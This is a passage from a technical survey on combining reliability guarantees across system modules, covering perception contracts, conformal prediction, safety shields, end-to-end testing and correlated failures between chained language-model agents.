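The same rule can bound the chance of a bad outcome when an error has to get past several checks. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR-Med, a system that answers questions about a table of data on 532 infants with suspected brain injury from a lack of oxygen around birth. One language-model agent translates the question into a database query, runs it and drafts an answer. Fixed checks then examine details such as units, arithmetic and the choice of patients. If the draft passes, a second agent from a different company accepts it, sends it back or declines to answer. The system allows one repair.

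For a single attempt, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is

P(wrong) × P(passes the checks | wrong) × P(second agent accepts | wrong and passes the checks).

Dehkalani and colleagues stress that running the second agent separately does not make its errors statistically independent of the first agent's. Both agents may misread an ambiguous question in the same way. The last factor accounts for this because it covers only wrong answers that have already passed the checks. These are probably harder to spot than wrong answers in general, so using the second agent's overall error rate could greatly understate this factor. If a check reliably detects every error of a certain kind, the factor for errors of that kind passing it is exactly zero.

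Only the first agent's error rate has been measured so far. It gave 83 correct responses out of 125, with five attempts at each of 25 questions, for an error rate of 33.6%. Until someone measures the other two factors, each could be as high as one, and 33.6% is the only estimate available for the chance of accepting a wrong first draft. If the checks let through half of the wrong drafts and the second agent accepted a fifth of those, the chance would be 0.336 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.034. This tenfold reduction comes entirely from the last two values, which are invented. The designers also used the benchmark to correct the system's prompts, so the first agent may do worse on new questions.

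Repair adds a second path with its own conditional probabilities. The full formula adds the chance of a repair multiplied by the chance that the second attempt leads to an accepted wrong answer. Reusing the first attempt's error rate of 33.6% for the second attempt would be a mistake, because the questions that need a repair are unlikely to be typical. The first agent was right in every response to counting questions but in only 30% of responses to questions that compared groups. If 30% of questions go to repair, 60% of the second drafts are wrong, and the checks perform as before, the total is 0.034 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.052. Using the first attempt's error rate for both attempts would give 0.044.

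### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

*ScenicProver* is a software framework for combining factors that come from different methods. A user can run a component in simulation and calculate a statistical lower bound on how often it meets its contract. For simple components, the user can write a proof and check it with the proof assistant Lean 4, which gives a probability of one. The user can also assume a probability and a confidence level, based for example on a manufacturer's specification.

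Its rule for composing two contracts is not the chain rule. If the evidence shows that the contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, at confidence levels c₁ and c₂, then the composed contract holds with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁ × c₂.

The framework therefore adds the failure probabilities and multiplies the confidence levels. The addition fits its contracts, which are implication guarantees, and does not require failures to be independent. Multiplying the confidence levels requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent, as they are when the tests use separate random samples. This assumption matters little in practice, because two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined confidence of 99.8001% if they are independent and at least 99.8% if they are not.

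Conditional probabilities enter through another operation, which the framework calls a weak merge. The engineer splits the possible scenes into those that satisfy an assumption and those that do not, obtains a bound for each group and weights the bounds by how often each group occurs. In the running example, perception succeeds with probability 0.99 in clear light and 0.8 in glare, so the merged figure is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.971. This lets the engineer use a different kind of evidence for each group. If the camera's maker guaranteed its performance in clear light, the perception team could spend its whole testing budget on glare.

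The main case study uses this advantage on a simulated emergency braking system. The car measures the distance ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and takes the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The median is accurate if two of the three readings are, so a proof covers the 35% of scenes that meet both conditions, and simulation covers the other 65%. A second proof shows that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured gap is too small. The last guarantee, that full braking slows the car sufficiently with a probability of at least 0.99, is an assumption.

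After eight hours of simulation, this combination gave a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability of keeping a safe distance. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, the same computing time gave 91.55%. The combined analysis had already reached 93.27% after fifteen minutes. In a second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the rated conditions covered 53% of scenes. The bound after eight hours was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing the whole drone.

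These gains depend on the manufacturers' guarantees being true. In the braking study, each percentage point of covered scenes in which a guarantee failed could lower the true probability by 0.35 points, so failures in about 9% of those scenes could erase the three-point advantage. The bounds also apply only to the simulated car and drone. Within those limits, the studies show that gathering evidence for each module separately can save a great deal of testing. They support the modular part of the case for conditional guarantees, though the final sum uses the implication form.

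### When a monitor stands in for success

A test engineer can check whether perception succeeded by comparing its estimate with a more precise measurement. The vehicle cannot do this on the road, because if it had that measurement it would not need the estimate. It can instead use a monitor, a component that checks perception's output, perhaps by comparing the camera with a radar, and either passes the output to the controller or triggers a fallback such as slowing down. In operation, the vehicle can therefore act only on the monitor's verdict, which is not the same event as upstream success.

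Bensalem and colleagues want this verdict to be fixed before the robot moves and deterministic, so that the same estimate of the surroundings always gets the same answer. Such a verdict is easy to audit but can still be wrong. They acknowledge that the user layer can approve a plan that breaks the rules, which is why its success probability is below one. Yet when they explain how upstream filtering could raise the next layer's probability to 0.94, they refer to the 4 to 6% of plans that the user layer blocks. Blocking a plan changes which plans the operational layer receives, but it is a different event from letting a bad plan through, which is what the missing 5% in the user layer's 0.95 measures.

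Adding an invented monitor to the running example shows how much the difference can matter.

| Perception | Monitor passes | Of these, unsafe | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 9,600 | 45 | 110 |
| Fails | 80 | 40 | 210 |
| All | 9,680 | 85 | 320 |

Let V be the event that the monitor passes the output. P(V) is 0.968, and P(D | V) is 9,595 / 9,680 = 0.9912. The controller is unsafe in 0.88% of the runs that the monitor passes, compared with 0.50% of the runs in which perception succeeded, because the monitor passes 80 bad estimates. An engineer who multiplies P(V) from the vehicle's logs by the control team's figure for P(D | U) gets 0.9631. The true probability that the monitor passes the output and the vehicle stays safe is 0.9595, so the engineer's figure is too high by 36 runs in 10,000.

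One correct method is to use V throughout and multiply P(V) by P(D | V). Both can be measured in ordinary driving without knowing the true distances, so this is the practical choice for a vehicle in service. The control team then has to test with everything the monitor passes, including what it passes by mistake, and repeat the tests if anyone changes the monitor.

The other method treats the monitor as a module in its own right:

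P(V) × P(U | V) × P(D | U and V) = 0.968 × 0.9917 × 0.9953 = 0.9555.

The control team can keep assuming accurate estimates, while a separate team certifies how often a passed estimate is accurate. The result is slightly lower because it leaves out the 40 runs in which the monitor passed a bad estimate but the vehicle stayed safe. Both methods leave the 320 rejected runs to the fallback, which needs its own probability of keeping the vehicle safe.

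### When the factors come from the same runs

Suppose a company tests the whole vehicle in n runs. Perception succeeds in m of them, and the vehicle stays safe in k of those m. The estimate of P(U) is m/n, the estimate of P(D | U) is k/m, and their product is

(m/n) × (k/m) = k/n.

This is the share of runs with joint success, which the company could have counted directly. The two factors may help an engineer find the weaker module, but they contain no extra evidence about joint success.

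Splitting the data can make the guarantee worse. To bound the product, the engineer needs a lower bound on each factor, and can get 95% confidence in both by requiring 97.5% for each. With the usual normal approximation, the 10,000 runs give lower bounds of 0.9677 and 0.9935, whose product is 0.9615. Applying the same approximation directly to the 9,661 joint successes gives a higher bound of 0.9631. The loss grows with the length of the chain. Ten modules, each with a conditional success probability of 0.99, have a joint success probability of 0.904, but if the lower bound on each is 0.985, the product of the bounds is 0.860.

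The decomposition is useful when the factors rest on different evidence. Labelled images are much cheaper than complete test drives, and a simulator can run the controller on accurate estimates continuously. With a million independent images, 100,000 simulated runs and the same success rates as before, the product of the two lower bounds rises to 0.9653. A proof would give a stronger guarantee than simulation, because it replaces a statistical estimate with certainty about the modelled controller. The images and simulated runs still have to represent the same mix of driving conditions.

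For systems built on language models, Bensalem and colleagues accept that even the individual factors are hard to estimate. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so its records are not the independent samples that standard statistical bounds require. Methods for dependent data exist, but nobody has yet adapted them to a chain of different layers that share a model. They therefore describe their formulas as "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". They add that replacing the language model requires re-estimating every layer's probability from new runs.

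Old figures are easier to reuse when a change affects only the last module. A team that improves the controller can keep the old P(U) and re-estimate only P(D | U), as long as the new controller does not change what the cameras see. A change to perception can alter both figures. If the perception team eliminated every failure in the running example, P(U) would rise to one, but P(D | U) would then include the 200 glare runs in which perception used to fail. If the controller kept its existing success rates with accurate estimates, it would be safe in 0.9941 of runs. Multiplying the new P(U) by the old P(D | U) of 0.99495 would therefore overstate joint success by about nine runs in 10,000.

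## The case for a guarantee that covers every permitted upstream output

A conditional guarantee averages over the estimates that perception supplies, so it can weaken when perception improves, even if the controller stays the same. Many researchers in formal verification would rather the control team prove that the vehicle stays safe for every estimate that meets perception's specification. That guarantee holds however often each estimate occurs.

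### From an average to a minimum

Let g(y) be the chance of downstream success when the upstream output is y. Then

P(D | U) = Σ P(Y = y | U) × g(y),

where Y is the output of a random run and the sum covers all accepted outputs. For outputs on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum. If g(y) = 1 for every accepted output, the average is 1 under any distribution, and the system is safe with probability at least P(U). If the control team can only show that g(y) is at least 1 − b, then

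P(U and D) ≥ P(U) × (1 − b).

Of the two lighting conditions in the running example, the controller succeeds less often in glare, at a rate of 0.95. Using that rate as the minimum gives a floor of 0.971 × 0.95 = 0.922, compared with 0.966 using the average. The floor allows for 486 unsafe runs among the accepted outputs, when only 49 occurred. In exchange, the control team's factor remains valid if perception or the weather changes. If perception never failed, the worst-case floor would be 0.95, still below the true rate of 0.9941.

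The 0.95 is still an average over all accurate estimates made in glare, and the controller may do worse with some of them. An estimate of 20 metres can occur in either light, so g(20 m) mixes two success rates in proportions that change with the weather. The control team must therefore either add lighting to the controller's inputs or prove its result for every kind of lighting. Formal proofs usually do the latter, letting everything outside the controller vary freely within stated limits, such as a maximum braking rate for the car ahead.

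The probability that the surroundings stay within those limits also matters. Perception was accurate in all 49 unsafe runs, so a proof that g(y) = 1 could be correct only if each of those runs broke one of the proof's assumptions, perhaps because another driver braked too hard. If E is the event that the surroundings stay within the limits, the proof shows that P(D) is at least P(U and E), which here cannot exceed 0.9661. Calculating this bound still requires an estimate of how often other drivers exceed the limits.

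### What a perception contract permits

The control team can only cover every accepted output if it knows exactly which outputs to accept. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, define a perception contract, which specifies the estimates that perception may give in each true state of the vehicle and its surroundings. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a compact version of the definition. They start from an invariant, a set R of safe states that the vehicle never leaves if perception is perfect. For each state x in R, the contract M(x) is a set of permitted outputs, and it must meet two conditions:

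- Conformance: in every state in R, and in every environment the contract covers, perception's actual output belongs to M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller acts on any output in M(x), the next state is also in R.

If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R stays there.

An invented car controller shows how the conditions work. The car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres. The gap can shrink by up to 2 metres in one step, but it does not shrink if the car brakes. The controller brakes whenever the estimated gap is below 13 metres. When the true gap is 12 metres or more, the next gap will be at least 10 metres whatever the car does, so the contract can permit any estimate. When the true gap is at least 10 but less than 12 metres, the car may need to brake, so the contract permits only estimates below 13 metres.

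Perception accurate to within one metre satisfies this contract, because it always reads a gap below 12 metres as less than 13. Every accepted output therefore has g(y) = 1. A tolerance of two metres is too loose, because perception could read a gap of 11.5 metres as 13.5. The car would then not brake, and the gap could fall to 9.5 metres.

The error the contract permits depends on the state. At a gap of 10 metres the estimate may be almost 3 metres too high, but at 11.9 metres it may be only 1.1 metres too high. The estimate may always be too low, because an underestimate only causes unnecessary braking. Astorga and colleagues make the same point about lane keeping, where a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. A fixed tolerance of one metre is easier to explain and test, but it counts many harmless errors as failures and so lowers P(U).

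Engineers would struggle to write such a contract by hand for a neural network, so Astorga and colleagues generate it from images whose true states are known. A learning algorithm proposes a logical formula that includes every observed pair of true state and estimate. A verification program then looks for a pair that satisfies the formula but would let the vehicle leave the invariant. If it finds one, the learner proposes a new formula that excludes that pair. Astorga and colleagues applied the method to an electric vehicle that follows lanes and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

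The two conditions need different evidence. Correctness depends on the controller's program and the equations of motion, so automated logic tools can prove it. Conformance depends on the camera's images, and nobody has formally specified which images correspond to which true state. Astorga and colleagues therefore propose testing conformance extensively, with field images and synthetic images of rare events. In the chain rule, the proof of correctness sets P(D | U) to one, and the conformance tests estimate P(U).

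### Acting on the riskiest state

A moving vehicle has no access to its true state, so it cannot look up M(x). Miao and colleagues instead work backwards from the output to the set of states that could have produced it, which they call the preimage of the contract. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest of these states. With a tolerance of two metres, an estimate of 13.5 metres could come from any gap between 11.5 and 15.5 metres. A controller that acts on 11.5 metres brakes, which removes the failure in the braking example.

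They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods gave 54 scenarios. The car completed all 54 safely when the simulator supplied the true measurements. With estimates from two neural networks, it completed only the nine scenarios under clear skies and left its lane or hit the car ahead in the other 45. Correcting the estimates made 33 of those 45 safe. The corrected car took on average 2.8% longer than the car with true measurements, so it did not become safe merely by driving very slowly.

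Miao and colleagues learned the sets of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, so they had no proof of conformance. On new data the true state lay inside the predicted set 91.2% of the time. They blame the remaining 12 unsafe scenarios on states that fell outside. But the three steering methods fared very differently with the same perception networks and the same learned sets:

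| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The theorem guarantees safety only if every observation falls within the sets. Nearly 9% of observations fell outside them, so most of the 33 successful runs probably included some violations, and the theorem cannot explain all of the improvement. Some controllers evidently tolerate violations better than others, and a guarantee limited to accepted outputs does not account for that tolerance.

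### Turning held-out errors into a bound

The one-metre tolerance came from what the controller needs. An engineer can also start from perception's record and ask how large an error to allow for. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, answers this without assuming anything about how the network works or what shape its errors follow. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the basic procedure:

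1. Measure K errors on data that nobody used to train the network.
2. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ.
3. Sort the errors and calculate p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. Use the p-th smallest error as the bound.

A new error then falls within the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. With 199 errors and δ = 0.05, p is 190. If the 190th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the next estimate will be accurate to within 0.8 metres with probability at least 0.95.

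The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If the new error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 200, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 190 smallest. This requires the errors to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

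A finite bound requires at least 19 errors at 95% confidence and at least 999 at 99.9%. The stated coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, so a 95% bound from one set of 199 errors may actually cover 93% or 97% of new errors.

With this method, the engineer chooses P(U) first and derives the specification from it. The control team then proves that the vehicle is safe for every error up to the bound. The controller in the braking example passes with a bound of 0.8 metres. If the engineer wanted 99% coverage and the bound rose to 1.4 metres, the proof would fail until the team raised the braking threshold from 13 metres to 13.4. P(U) would be higher, but the car would brake more often.

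### Reachability with a conformal bound

Few real controllers are simple enough to check by hand, but reachability analysis can automate the proof. For each time step, it calculates a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach from a given starting region with errors up to the bound. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that the two methods can be combined. If the perception errors stay within their bounds throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α, the vehicle stays within the calculated sets with at least the same probability. This is the worst-case argument with g(y) = 1, where U covers a whole run and the bounds vary with the vehicle's position.

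They applied it to two systems. The first was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and another, which earlier work had verified assuming exact measurements, controlled the thrust. The second was a one-tenth-scale racing car that used laser scans to steer round a corner.

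| | Mountain Car | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | 90 steps | 50 steps (5 seconds) |
| Runs for setting the bounds | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Runs for testing them | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Target coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Verification time | 256 hours | 212.5 hours |

The analysis shows that the racing car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from every wall with probability at least 95%. An earlier conformal method, whose bounds change with time instead of position, could verify a distance of at most 19.99 centimetres. On Mountain Car, the new method's sets had a total width of 4.360, compared with 5.508 for the older method's best result, but the new method's calculation took about five times as long.

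The guarantee still permits a failure in one run out of twenty, and each run is only a single corner. The entire 5% comes from perception, because the analysis counts every run outside the error bounds as a possible crash. Certifying 99.9% would require wider error bounds, and the analysis might then no longer show that the car clears the walls.

### Shields

Some perception modules choose from a list of states instead of estimating a distance. A network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway might report only that the aircraft is left of the centreline and pointing straight ahead. Conformal prediction then produces a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, can use this set.

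Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build such a shield in two stages. First, they assume that the true state is known and calculate, for every state and action, the probability that the vehicle will become unsafe within a few steps if it makes the best possible choices after that action. They allow the action if this probability is below a limit. Second, during operation, the shield allows an action only if it is allowed in every state in the predicted set.

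Suppose an aircraft near the left edge may go straight or right, one on the centreline may do anything, and one near the right edge may only turn left. If the predicted set contains the left edge and the centreline, the shield permits going straight or right. If it contains both edges, no action is safe in every state in the set, so the shield permits none.

In their case study, a small simulated robot replaced the aircraft. They collected 5,500 images, used 15% of them for calibration and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. They set the coverage to 95%, 99% or 99.5% and calculated the outcomes for journeys of up to 30 steps. For comparison, they used a shield that relied on the network's single best estimate.

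Conformal prediction generally lowered the probability that the robot would leave the taxiway or turn too far. At 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and completed its journey more often than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, these failures were even less common, but largely because the robot was very likely to get stuck first, and it completed fewer journeys than with the ordinary shield.

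Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck vehicle could stop, take another reading or call a human operator, but they do not model this. An engineer calculating the overall probability of safety would need a figure for how safe that fallback is, as with the runs that a monitor rejects.

### The cost of wide sets

The stuck robot shows the most practical drawback of worst-case guarantees. Permitting more outputs raises P(U), but each added output can only reduce the controller's available actions or make the proof harder. In reachability analysis the problem also grows over time, because a wide set of states at one step leads to a wider set at the next.

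Part of the excess comes from shortcuts in the calculation, and more computing time can remove it. The controller of Geng and colleagues' racing car always steers fully left or fully right, so uncertainty about the car's position splits the analysis into many branches. To save time, the program merges similar branches into larger sets. With the same car and perception, it could verify a clearance of only 8.99 centimetres in 49.3 hours when limited to 25 branches per step, but 20.95 centimetres in 109.4 hours when limited to 100. Allowing more than 100 branches did not increase the verified clearance.

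Engineers can also weigh possible states by how probable they are. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), Scarbro and Mangal track the probability of each state given the vehicle's earlier actions and observations. They know these probabilities only within ranges, so their shield allows an action if its chance of being acceptable reaches a chosen threshold even in the worst case within those ranges.

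In their worked example there are two states, and an action is safe only in state 1. The probability of state 1 starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The vehicle then makes an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest updated probability of state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538.

The shield allows the action at a threshold of 0.5 but blocks it at 0.6. An older shield by Carr and colleagues considers only which states are possible, so it would block the action at any threshold. Scarbro and Mangal find that this can make the older shield too restrictive to use.

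The method replaces the requirement that g(y) = 1 with a lower bound of 1 − b, which is often more realistic, but it takes a lot of computation. The version with a full guarantee works on small models but not on the largest ones tested, and a faster version based on sampling does not have the same guarantee.

### P(U) is still an estimate

A worst-case proof protects only the downstream factor against changes in operating conditions. Suppose half of the runs in the running example took place in glare instead of a tenth. P(U) would fall from 0.971 to 0.895 and joint success to 0.8745. Measuring P(U) again would give a valid floor of 0.895 × 0.95 = 0.850, but an engineer who kept the old 0.971 would still claim a floor of 0.922, which is higher than the actual joint success. Critics can fairly say that the method still leaves one of the two factors, P(U), dependent on typical conditions.

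The controller can cause the same problem by changing where the vehicle goes. Scarbro and colleagues recognise that their shield does this. The original calibration data come from a vehicle that chooses its actions at random, but a shielded vehicle visits different states, so it sees different images. Because the errors may no longer be exchangeable, Scarbro and colleagues do not claim to have proved that each action the shield allows is safe with the stated probability. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but they have not yet tested whether this works.

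Scarbro and Mangal estimate perception's behaviour separately for each true state, because a new controller changes how often the aircraft is near the edge of the taxiway but not how often the network misreads an image taken from there. They calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each output in each state, and set each interval's confidence level so that all the intervals are correct at once with a chosen probability. This can take a lot of data. A model with 15 states and 15 possible outputs needs 225 intervals, so for 95% confidence in all of them, each needs about 99.98% confidence.

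With these intervals, the guarantee still holds if the controller changes, but it may not hold if the surroundings change too much. The intervals allow for the error from a limited sample. If fog makes the network misread images far more often than in the calibration data, the true probabilities can fall outside the intervals, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Scarbro and Mangal say that a model built from finite data cannot fully avoid this risk.

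### Testing conformance or proving it

Engineers would not need to estimate conformance if they could calculate every image the camera might produce. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, do this for simple simulated scenes. They divide the scene into objects, such as the two links of a swinging arm, and calculate the range of values each pixel can take as the objects move through a given range of positions. They then pass these pixel ranges through the neural-network controller and the equations of motion to find every possible next state.

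The method produced useful bounds several steps ahead for three standard control tasks, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Calculating the image bounds took at most about 26 seconds for the largest images. The bounds were looser for later steps and generally looser for larger images.

Within the simulation, this replaces the conformance tests with a proof. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires a known model of the scene and that a real vehicle would also need a guarantee that the simulation matches reality. A road in the rain is much harder than a simulated scene to divide into objects that only shift and rotate.

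*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes an alternative that replaces the camera and perception with a learned substitute. The substitute takes the true state and additional inputs that represent variation in the camera images. The verifier divides the possible starting states into small cells and first simulates many samples from each cell to look for a failure. It then calculates bounds on every observation the substitute could produce from the cell, on the controller's responses and on the states that follow.

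A learned image generator can represent effects that nobody knows how to write down, but Estornell and colleagues criticise such generators because bounds on their output may not contain every image a real camera could produce. A team that uses either method on a real vehicle therefore has to measure how often the camera's images, or the estimates based on them, stay within the modelled range. That frequency replaces P(U) in the floor.

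## The case for measuring the modules together

Worst-case proofs and conditional guarantees both require engineers to combine separate pieces of evidence, which may describe different conditions. Engineers can avoid this mismatch by running the modules together and recording how each performs in the same run.

### The end-to-end test

The simplest joint measurement is an end-to-end test, in which engineers run the whole vehicle and count the safe runs. In the running example, 9,806 of the 10,000 runs end safely, and the normal approximation gives a 95% lower bound of 0.9783 on P(D). The same runs give a lower bound of 0.9631 on joint success, because joint success excludes the 145 runs that ended safely after a perception failure.

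An end-to-end test includes every interaction between the modules, even those nobody has thought of. Engineers don't have to write a specification for perception or model the effect of glare. But the result applies only to the exact modules tested, so if either team changes its module, the engineers have to repeat the whole test. A failed run also doesn't show by itself which module to repair.

Strict targets need very large tests. If the vehicle is unsafe in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test with no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

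p = 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Showing that a vehicle is unsafe in at most 1 run in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

A vehicle that just meets the target will probably not pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74%, so the vehicle needs to be about ten times safer than the claim to have a good chance of passing. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 runs.

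Measuring the rate of road deaths takes far more testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, one of its calculations found that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. The report puts some requirements at hundreds of billions of miles. A similar calculation in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025), with a safety factor of 2, gives about 844 million failure-free miles.

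All these figures assume independent runs. Suppose a company makes 100 runs a day for 300 days, and the weather determines whether a day's runs all succeed or all fail. The company then has 300 independent results instead of 30,000, and a test without failures gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the failure probability.

With language models, the shared condition may be a prompt. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when the answers were independent draws. A link appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt.

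*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for correlation between tests with a Bayesian method, which updates an assessor's initial beliefs as results arrive. A failure can eventually help the assessor if a long series of successes follows it. Strong correlation then becomes less likely, because correlated runs would have produced more failures, and confidence in the reliability claim can approach certainty.

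### Two agents that fail on the same missions

Joint runs can also measure how strongly the modules' failures depend on each other. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) did this for pairs of language-model agents in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a preprint by independent researchers. The first author is affiliated with Qualixar, which develops the software the paper evaluates.

An earlier version of their framework multiplied the probabilities that the first agent meets its contract, that the handoff to the second agent is valid, and that the second agent meets its contract. To justify the product, it assumed that

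P(D | U and H) = P(D | H),

where U is the first agent's success, D is the second agent's success and H is a valid handoff. In other words, once the handoff is valid, the first agent's success gives no further information about the second's.

The chain rule uses P(D | U and H). The assumption lets an engineer replace it with P(D | H), which the second agent's team can measure without knowing whether the first agent succeeded. These probabilities can differ if a handoff can be valid even when the first agent failed. For example, the first agent might draft a refund for the wrong amount, and the draft would pass a handoff check that confirms only that it contains an amount and an order number. If the first agent made the mistake because the refund policy is confusing, the second agent will probably misread the policy too, so P(D | H) will be lower than P(D | U and H). The two probabilities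 would be equal if the check caught every failure of the first agent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks, which they call missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. The first agent always used mistral-small-24b. The second used the same model for 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same company for 6,000, and a Google model for the remaining 6,000. Fixed code scored every result, and the team recorded its hypotheses in its own code repository before generating the results.

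With the same model in both roles, the counts were:

| | Second agent succeeds | Second agent fails | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent succeeds | 3,582 | 52 | 3,634 |
| First agent fails | 189 | 2,177 | 2,366 |
| All | 3,771 | 2,229 | 6,000 |

At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of them, or 90.0%. The phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no outcomes are independent and 1 when they always match, was 0.916. The conditional probabilities follow from the table:

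- P(D | U) = 3,582 / 3,634 = 0.986.
- P(D | not U) = 189 / 2,366 = 0.080.

The first agent succeeded on 60.6% of missions and the second on 62.9%. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted joint success rate of 38.1%, but both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions. The chain rule gives the correct figure because it multiplies the first agent's success rate by the second agent's success rate on missions where the first succeeded (0.606 × 0.986 = 0.597).

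Assuming independence therefore makes this chain's estimated success probability much too low, as it did in the running example. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this happens in any two-agent chain with positive dependence. They also warn that the error from multiplying "runs against the operator" when the second agent is a backup and the system fails only if both agents fail. Under independence, both agents would fail on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%, so a second copy of the same model is a much weaker backup than it would be if failures were independent.

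The experiment doesn't directly test the handoff assumption, because the counts include missions whether or not the handoff was valid. A direct test would use only missions with a valid handoff and check whether the second agent succeeds more often when the first has succeeded.

### Success as a filter for easy cases

The second agent succeeded on 63% of all missions but on 98.6% of those where the first agent succeeded. One possible reason is that the first agent's success selects the easy missions. In an invented example, 60% of missions are easy and each agent succeeds on 99% of them. The other 40% are hard, and each agent succeeds on 5% of them. The agents have no other connection. Then:

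- P(U) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.614.
- P(U and D) = 0.6 × 0.99² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.589.
- P(D | U) = 0.589 / 0.614 = 0.959.

The phi coefficient is 0.89, close to the measured 0.916. The second agent's team could truthfully guarantee a 0.95 success rate conditional on the first agent's success, even if the second agent fails on 95% of hard missions, because only 3% of the missions on which the first agent succeeds are hard. The conditional rate therefore contains almost no information about hard missions.

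Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested a design in which three agents attempt the same mission without seeing each other's work. Two agents with the same model both failed on about 83% of the missions where either failed. If each agent succeeds on 61% of missions, the rate the paper uses for this design, one agent succeeds on about 94% of the missions where the other does. The agents can't help each other, so the rise from 61% to 94% must come from what they share, including the model's weak points and the difficulty of the mission.

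Agents with different models share many of these difficult cases. When the second agent used the Google model, both agents still failed on 79.4% of the missions where either failed, and P(D | U) was 0.940. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or architecture. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so better models will not necessarily fail more independently.

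In the two-agent chain, however, selection is only part of the explanation. In a secondary test, Bhardwaj and colleagues used a stronger model, grok-4.5, as the first agent and kept mistral-small-24b as the second. The first agent then failed on only 1.7% of 1,901 missions, so its successes included nearly all the hard ones. If mission difficulty were all that mattered, the second agent should still have failed on about 37% of missions. It failed on 5.9%, and when the first agent succeeded, the second succeeded 95.7% of the time.

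The second agent evidently benefits from receiving correct work, and in this chain that seems to matter more than selection. A secondary test with one stronger model is limited evidence about other chains. Still, an engineer who sees only the original 0.986 cannot tell how much of it comes from easy missions. To find out, the second agent's team would have to give the agent correct upstream outputs on hard missions and count its successes.

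### A floor from partial joint measurements

Engineers may have run some of the modules together without running the complete system. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore define three tiers of evidence for a lower bound on the probability that every agent succeeds. All three assume that the missions are independent draws from one distribution.

| Tier | Evidence | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All the agents ran together on the same missions | Count the joint successes and compute a lower confidence bound |
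| 1 | Only some groups of agents ran together | Find the lowest joint success rate consistent with the measurements |
| 2 | Partial measurements and an assumed form of dependence | Fit a statistical model and use its prediction |

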